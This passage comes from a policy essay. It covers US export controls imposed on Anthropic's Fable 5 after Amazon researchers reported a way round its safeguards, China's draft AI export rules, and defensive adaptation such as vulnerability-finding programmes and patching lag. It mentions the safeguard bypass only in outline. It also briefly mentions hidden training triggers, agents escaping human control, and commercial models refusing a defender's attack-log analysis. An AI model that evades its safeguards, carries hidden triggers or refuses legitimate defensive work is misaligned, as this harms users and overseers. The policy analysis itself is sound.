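Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The government can send one without consulting the public, and had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, calls these controls unprecedented. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners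 from every country.

Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

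Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. As the company understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws it saw in a demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic said that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to bypass the safeguards and had found no method that worked broadly. It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases.

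Outsiders could not fully settle this dispute because the government had not published its evidence. A group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to withdraw the order, warning that the ban could help America's adversaries (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026). Officials had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). This selective restriction is hard to explain if the danger was the hacking ability itself, though the government could reply that only Anthropic had refused its request.

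On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls after the company had added safeguards against Amazon's method. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again, while Mythos 5 went to American organisations first. Anthropic planned to work with the government to extend access to more members of Project Glasswing, including foreign ones, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

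Critics of the order wanted a more predictable process. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government had no standard way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedies. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. With a closed model, a milder order could have restricted hacking requests or suspended certain users without affecting other users.

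### Whether using a model means exporting it

If a customer in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the developer's servers and only the answer crosses the border. Lawyers disagree about whether this is an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

| Possible export | Who would be affected | Legal argument |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees and anyone who receives the file | Strong, because the weights are the technology itself |
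| Dangerous answers | Foreigners who ask for help with attacks, for example | Arguable, because an answer could contain controlled technical information |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign customer | Doubtful, because users don't receive the weights or the code |

The order is hardest to defend in applying to any use of the models. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But according to the essay in Harvard Law Review, a customer who receives an answer from a model has not received the technology. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

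The government could argue that a foreign company might collect enough answers to copy a model's abilities through distillation, a risk Anthropic itself has warned about. The essay responds by comparing models with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and it is compiled into a version that computers run and that is very hard to read. The rules on deemed exports cover the source code but not the compiled version, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model through laborious questioning would not make every answer an export.

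A model's dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled "technology", which includes information needed to develop certain products. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not identify any particular kind of answer. Congress could remove some of the doubt by changing the law, as the House tried to do with its remote-access bill.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case less urgent but left the legal question open. A ruling for Legion might not have stopped the government from controlling unpublished weights. Export law fits weights best while their developer keeps them private, and largely stops applying when the developer publishes them.

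### Where export controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that well-targeted export controls can still reduce the risks. The best targets are resources that people can't copy for free, especially advanced chips.

Developing a model takes far more chips than running one. A server with eight chips would have to run continuously for about 30 years to match the computing time OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, yet the finished model runs on one chip. A government that keeps thousands of advanced chips from a foreign developer can therefore delay the developer's next model, but it will have great difficulty stopping people from running models the developer has already released. A shortage of chips would still limit how many agents someone could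 run at once.

Even export controls on chips have gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology says that the US decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China gives Chinese developers more computing power, and that the licence conditions are hard to enforce after delivery. Foreign companies can also rent chips abroad. According to an article on technological power in Just Security, export controls may gain time and still matter in fields such as chip-making equipment, but they can't determine who leads in AI when open models let people everywhere build on one another's work.

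Defenders can use that time to repair software, but restrictions on American companies can push customers elsewhere. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the June shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models and showed foreign customers that Washington could cut off an American model at any time. The effect on foreign customers seems likely, but the benefit to Chinese developers is harder to establish because their models were already improving quickly and cost less before the shutdown.

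Governments can also act before a developer publishes its weights, but the United States has not settled its procedure. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (October 2026) called the White House's unpublished testing framework a de facto licensing system and noted that it was unclear whether companies could still share the models it covered with other governments.

### China's draft controls

China may make the most important export decisions for open-weight models, since the strongest ones are Chinese. In July 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the country was considering restrictions on AI exports, including open-weight models. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and large groups of linked computers.

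The draft is nearly the reverse of the American order. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use one through a website, app or programming interface. A Chinese company could therefore let customers in Paris use its model online, but might need a licence to install the same model on a server there. This would keep the weights under Chinese control while letting the company earn money from foreign users.

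Technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, as it generally is in the United States. New open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. If that process covers publishing the weights of a restricted model, China could stop a release before anyone could download the files. Officials might approve nearly everything, or they might hold back models that could give foreign rivals an advantage while paying less attention to misuse.

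The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal did not immediately stop open releases of strong models, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

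### Chinese models in American companies

American politicians are also worried about businesses that depend on Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they found that start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and performed well. The chairs' examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

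The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September that the Open-Source AI Leadership Act would also promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

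A more far-reaching proposal, described in a Lawfare article, would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The article also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Many of them have a commercial interest because they sell or use products that depend on open models, but a ban would also hurt hospitals and small software companies that can't afford closed ones.

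Much of this debate mixes worries about foreign influence with worries about uncontrolled agents. The worries about foreign influence are that a Chinese model might have absorbed government censorship, that it might behave badly in response to a hidden trigger someone planted during training, or that a country could come to depend on a foreign supplier that stops publishing new versions. An uncontrolled agent built on an American model can be just as dangerous as one built on a Chinese model.

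If a company sends customer records to an AI model service in China, the operator may be able to read them. If the company instead downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines, it avoids much of that risk but loses the outside supervision that might catch an attack.

| Measure | Effect on foreign influence | Effect on uncontrolled agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bar Chinese models from federal contracts | Reduces it in government work | Almost none, since attackers don't need contracts |
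| Promote American open models | Reduces dependence on China | Could increase the risk by making more strong models available |
| Make American hosts liable for Chinese models | Makes the models harder for American businesses to use | Small, since attackers can download them elsewhere |
| Test strong models from any country before release | Small, unless testers also look for censorship and hidden triggers | Could reduce the risk if developers cooperate |

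Procurement rules make sense for a ministry that can't risk a hidden trigger in its software. They are easier to enforce than a ban on downloading, because the government can refuse to pay a supplier that breaks them. But a rule that covered every contractor could keep defenders from using tools such as GLM-5.2, which helped Hugging Face in July.

A Tech Policy Press article on risk reviews proposes treating the two problems separately. It opposes banning open models, whether foreign or domestic, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, just as developers of closed models should. That approach would apply to both Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi.

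## Preparing for agents that cannot be recalled

Rules on releases, hosting sites and exports can slow the spread of a strong model, but they do little about copies that people already have. Some researchers therefore advise governments to assume that open-weight models will soon give anyone all the capabilities of today's best closed models. They see the lag between the two mainly as time to prepare.

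### Treating spread as given

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The piece responds to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing weights and strengthening safeguards. Toner accepts that the danger is real but expects such a regime to fail, because any given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

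A regulator enforcing a fixed limit on AI capability would have to watch more people and smaller computers each year. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear weapons need less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it. Real nuclear controls have been very expensive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that they were somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. By contrast, people can copy model weights for almost nothing.

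Toner still supports some restrictions. Keeping a new model private for a few months lengthens the buffer, and so does forecasting a dangerous ability before it appears, but the extra time only helps if somebody uses it to prepare.

Bernardi and colleagues had already made a broader case for preparation, which they call adaptation. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Pre-release tests and export controls act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. If criminals use a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, the company can respond without knowing which model they used. It can make staff contact details harder to find, train people to spot the emails, and plant misleading documents among the real ones to make stolen files less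 useful. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from adapting to warming, and the OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

### Early access for defenders

Companies have taken this approach furthest in software security. They give defenders the strongest models first, so defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers can download a comparable model.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners and added about 150 more organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus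 4.6 two versions earlier.

By June, the scanning tool in OpenAI's Daybreak programme had covered more than 30,000 codebases, and human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Software had classed more than 500,000 findings as fixed, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the findings were.

Daybreak is also meant to solve the problem Hugging Face had in July, when commercial models refused to examine its attack log. Approved defenders can use OpenAI's general models without the usual filters ("Blue" access) or models trained for security work ("Red"). OpenAI tested both on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95% of them and the general model with Blue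 access completed 2%. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders, so most would still be refused if they tried to test a flaw by building a full attack.

Finding software flaws has become cheap. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes one run in which a model confirmed 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw could have let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per flaw, not counting the time maintainers need to review the repairs.

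### Where fixing fell behind

Besides helping its partners, Anthropic scans open-source software itself and publishes a running count of what happens to the flaws its models find there (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Found by a model, not yet checked | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
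| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Many of the reports were probably recent, since Anthropic's public list of findings nearly tripled between early September and early November.

A harsher account from the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 repairs, 15 of them since September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only entries that Anthropic's list marked as fixed, whereas Anthropic's total of 629 includes every repair that maintainers had released, even if they never answered the report. Neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft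 and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which gives it a reason to be critical, but repairs are far behind findings on either count.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the result would be the same if Anthropic's programme got flaws repaired before attackers found them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but outsiders can't check the 10,000 until it publishes more.

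Repairs are slow mainly because people have to make them. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. OpenAI cites research showing that fewer than ten developers wrote most of the new code in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied. Maintainers also spend time on reports they end up rejecting. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed six as minor, according to VulnCheck.

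Larger teams can do much better. Companies using one of Anthropic's public tools on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. TechSpot (2026) reports that Linux developers now fix nearly 2,000 flaws per release, up from about 500.

### Whether fixes arrive in time

AISI's July estimate put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, or roughly 120 to 210 days. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the day a closed model comes out, and attackers can't find it until an open-weight model catches up. Then

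days exposed = days to check + days to repair + days to install − lag in days

If checking takes 30 days, repair 14 and installation 30, a website is safe after 74 days, before the shortest lag ends. Suppose the same flaw is in a household device. The manufacturer needs 90 days to build and test an update, and owners take another 180 to install it. Including checking and repair, the total is 314 days, which leaves the device exposed for 194 days with a four-month lag and 104 days with a seven-month lag. These times are illustrative, but the second case is common. Anthropic found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, that would have let attackers set up convincing fake bank websites. The library's developers have fixed it, but each manufacturer still has to pass the fix on.

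A fix can also stall before it reaches a manufacturer. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses cases where developers fixed a flaw in a project's main code but not in the released version people use, leaving a patch gap that attackers can exploit.

Some systems can't be updated in time. These include devices whose makers have stopped supporting them, medical equipment that hospitals aren't allowed to alter without the manufacturer's approval, and factory or power-station controllers that stop only for planned maintenance. Their owners can replace them, disconnect them from the internet or restrict who can reach them. Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on any one fix, such as safer default settings, a second login step and detailed logs.

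October's repairs to PHP, a programming language, show a more careful way to release a fix. PHP runs about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, and two flaws could in some conditions have let strangers run code on those sites. A security firm found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of secret work with maintainers and internet companies to prepare protections before the announcement on 21 October. If a hosting company blocks attacks before they reach a website, the site has some protection even before its owner updates it. But Wiz's discovery shows that others can find a flaw while its first finders keep it secret. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) also points out that a flaw remains a risk wherever people keep running the old version without protection.

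The lag helps most with old flaws that defenders can repair before a strong open-weight model arrives. After that, each new fix opens a patch gap, and GLM-5.3 took less than two days to exploit the one in Firefox. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument from Anil Madhavapeddy that agents can build attacks from public clues, which weakens the usual period of secrecy. Defenders then have to install updates within days, however long the lag is. They may still benefit from a stronger closed model by using it to remove flaws before publishing new code.

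### Biology, fraud and other harms without a patch

The human immune system can't be updated remotely, as software can. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast but still longer than the whole lag in hacking. Governments therefore have to prepare for a biological attack well before they know which disease it would involve.

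One measure is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Before filling an order, the supplier compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. This works even if the customer planned everything with a locally run model. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that nobody can detect that kind of misuse through the cloud. Screening is weak if only some suppliers do it, since buyers can order from those that don't. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, included screening rules.

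Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, but stresses that these are examples from a non-specialist. Most would also help in a natural epidemic, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came.

Fraud is easier to prepare for because organisations can change their procedures in weeks. Mythos Preview helped one bank in Glasswing stop a $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A bank without such a model could get some of the same protection by calling customers back on a number it already has and requiring a second person to approve large payments.

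The table applies the three kinds of adaptation to these harms, using suggestions from Toner and from Bernardi and colleagues along with ordinary security practice.

| Harm | Make attempts harder | Make success less likely | Limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Cooperate across borders to catch attackers | Repair flaws and isolate old systems | Keep backups and spare systems |
| Biological attack | Screen DNA orders | Monitor outbreaks and supply protective equipment | Prepare vaccines and treatments |
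| Fraud | Hide staff contact details | Require a second approval | Freeze transfers and compensate victims |
| Election manipulation | Check that social media users are human | Label where images and videos come from | Investigate and, in extreme cases, rerun the vote |

Toner does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control. People have long dealt with the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. Backups and isolated networks would help against an agent with no operator, much as they help against a human attacker, but they would help less if the agent kept finding new methods faster than people could respond.

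### A shorter lag and unequal costs

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving defenders no time. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag was already shorter than the 90 days people conventionally wait before publishing a flaw they have found, although the lag in hacking was still about five months. A shrinking lag is a good reason to start earlier and to delay the strongest releases, but measures such as DNA screening are still worthwhile, because screening works however short the lag becomes.

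Preparation also costs money, and much of the work falls on people who don't have it. Górny (2026), a developer for Gentoo, a version of Linux, describes this in *The next circle of security hell*. Even after discarding worthless reports of flaws, maintainers have to decide how serious each remaining flaw is and whether a proposed repair breaks something else. Meanwhile, users complain because a scanner has flagged the program. Small hospitals and councils have a similar problem when they have to install more and more updates with the same staff.

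AI companies have offered some help. Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security in August (TNW, 2026). The credits pay for using a model, but maintainers are mostly short of time. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project addresses this more directly by paying security researchers to check reports and repairs before maintainers see them. Public money can also help. A German government agency funded a 2024 audit of PHP, and follow-up work on that audit turned up early signs of one of the flaws that developers repaired in October. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, wants governments to pay for repairs and long-term maintenance as well as audits.

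Early access also gives AI companies the power to decide who can defend themselves first. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered the European Union access to its cyber model, while Anthropic had not yet made a comparable offer, according to Quartz (2026). A company outside these programmes may have to wait while its competitors repair their products. OpenAI says such abilities should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few". By June it had agreements with several governments, but it still approves each applicant. Governments could publish criteria for access and give priority to hospitals, utilities and maintainers of widely used software.

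### Public funding for safer open models

Open-weight models give defenders access without anyone's approval. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the US government should pay for safer open models instead of banning them or leaving the market to China. The government would set performance and safety standards and promise to pay American developers whose open-weight models met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no share in the companies. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars, partly because developers struggle to raise money for models they give away.

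Hedlin also wants federal agencies to prefer secure American open-weight models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves. Closed developers could sell American open developers the right to distil closed models. Hedlin argues that other countries could adopt the resulting safety methods, and that the United States would have more credibility when negotiating shared standards with China if it had strong open-weight models of its own.

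Making government-funded open models safer is difficult because attackers can still undo the best safeguards, and filtering the training data works better for biology than for hacking. A funded model stronger than the best Chinese one would also shorten the lag between closed and open models, especially if its developer had bought distillation rights, leaving defenders less time. The government could reduce these problems by paying only for models that pass worst-case fine-tuning tests, and by giving defenders several months with each model before its developer publishes the weights.
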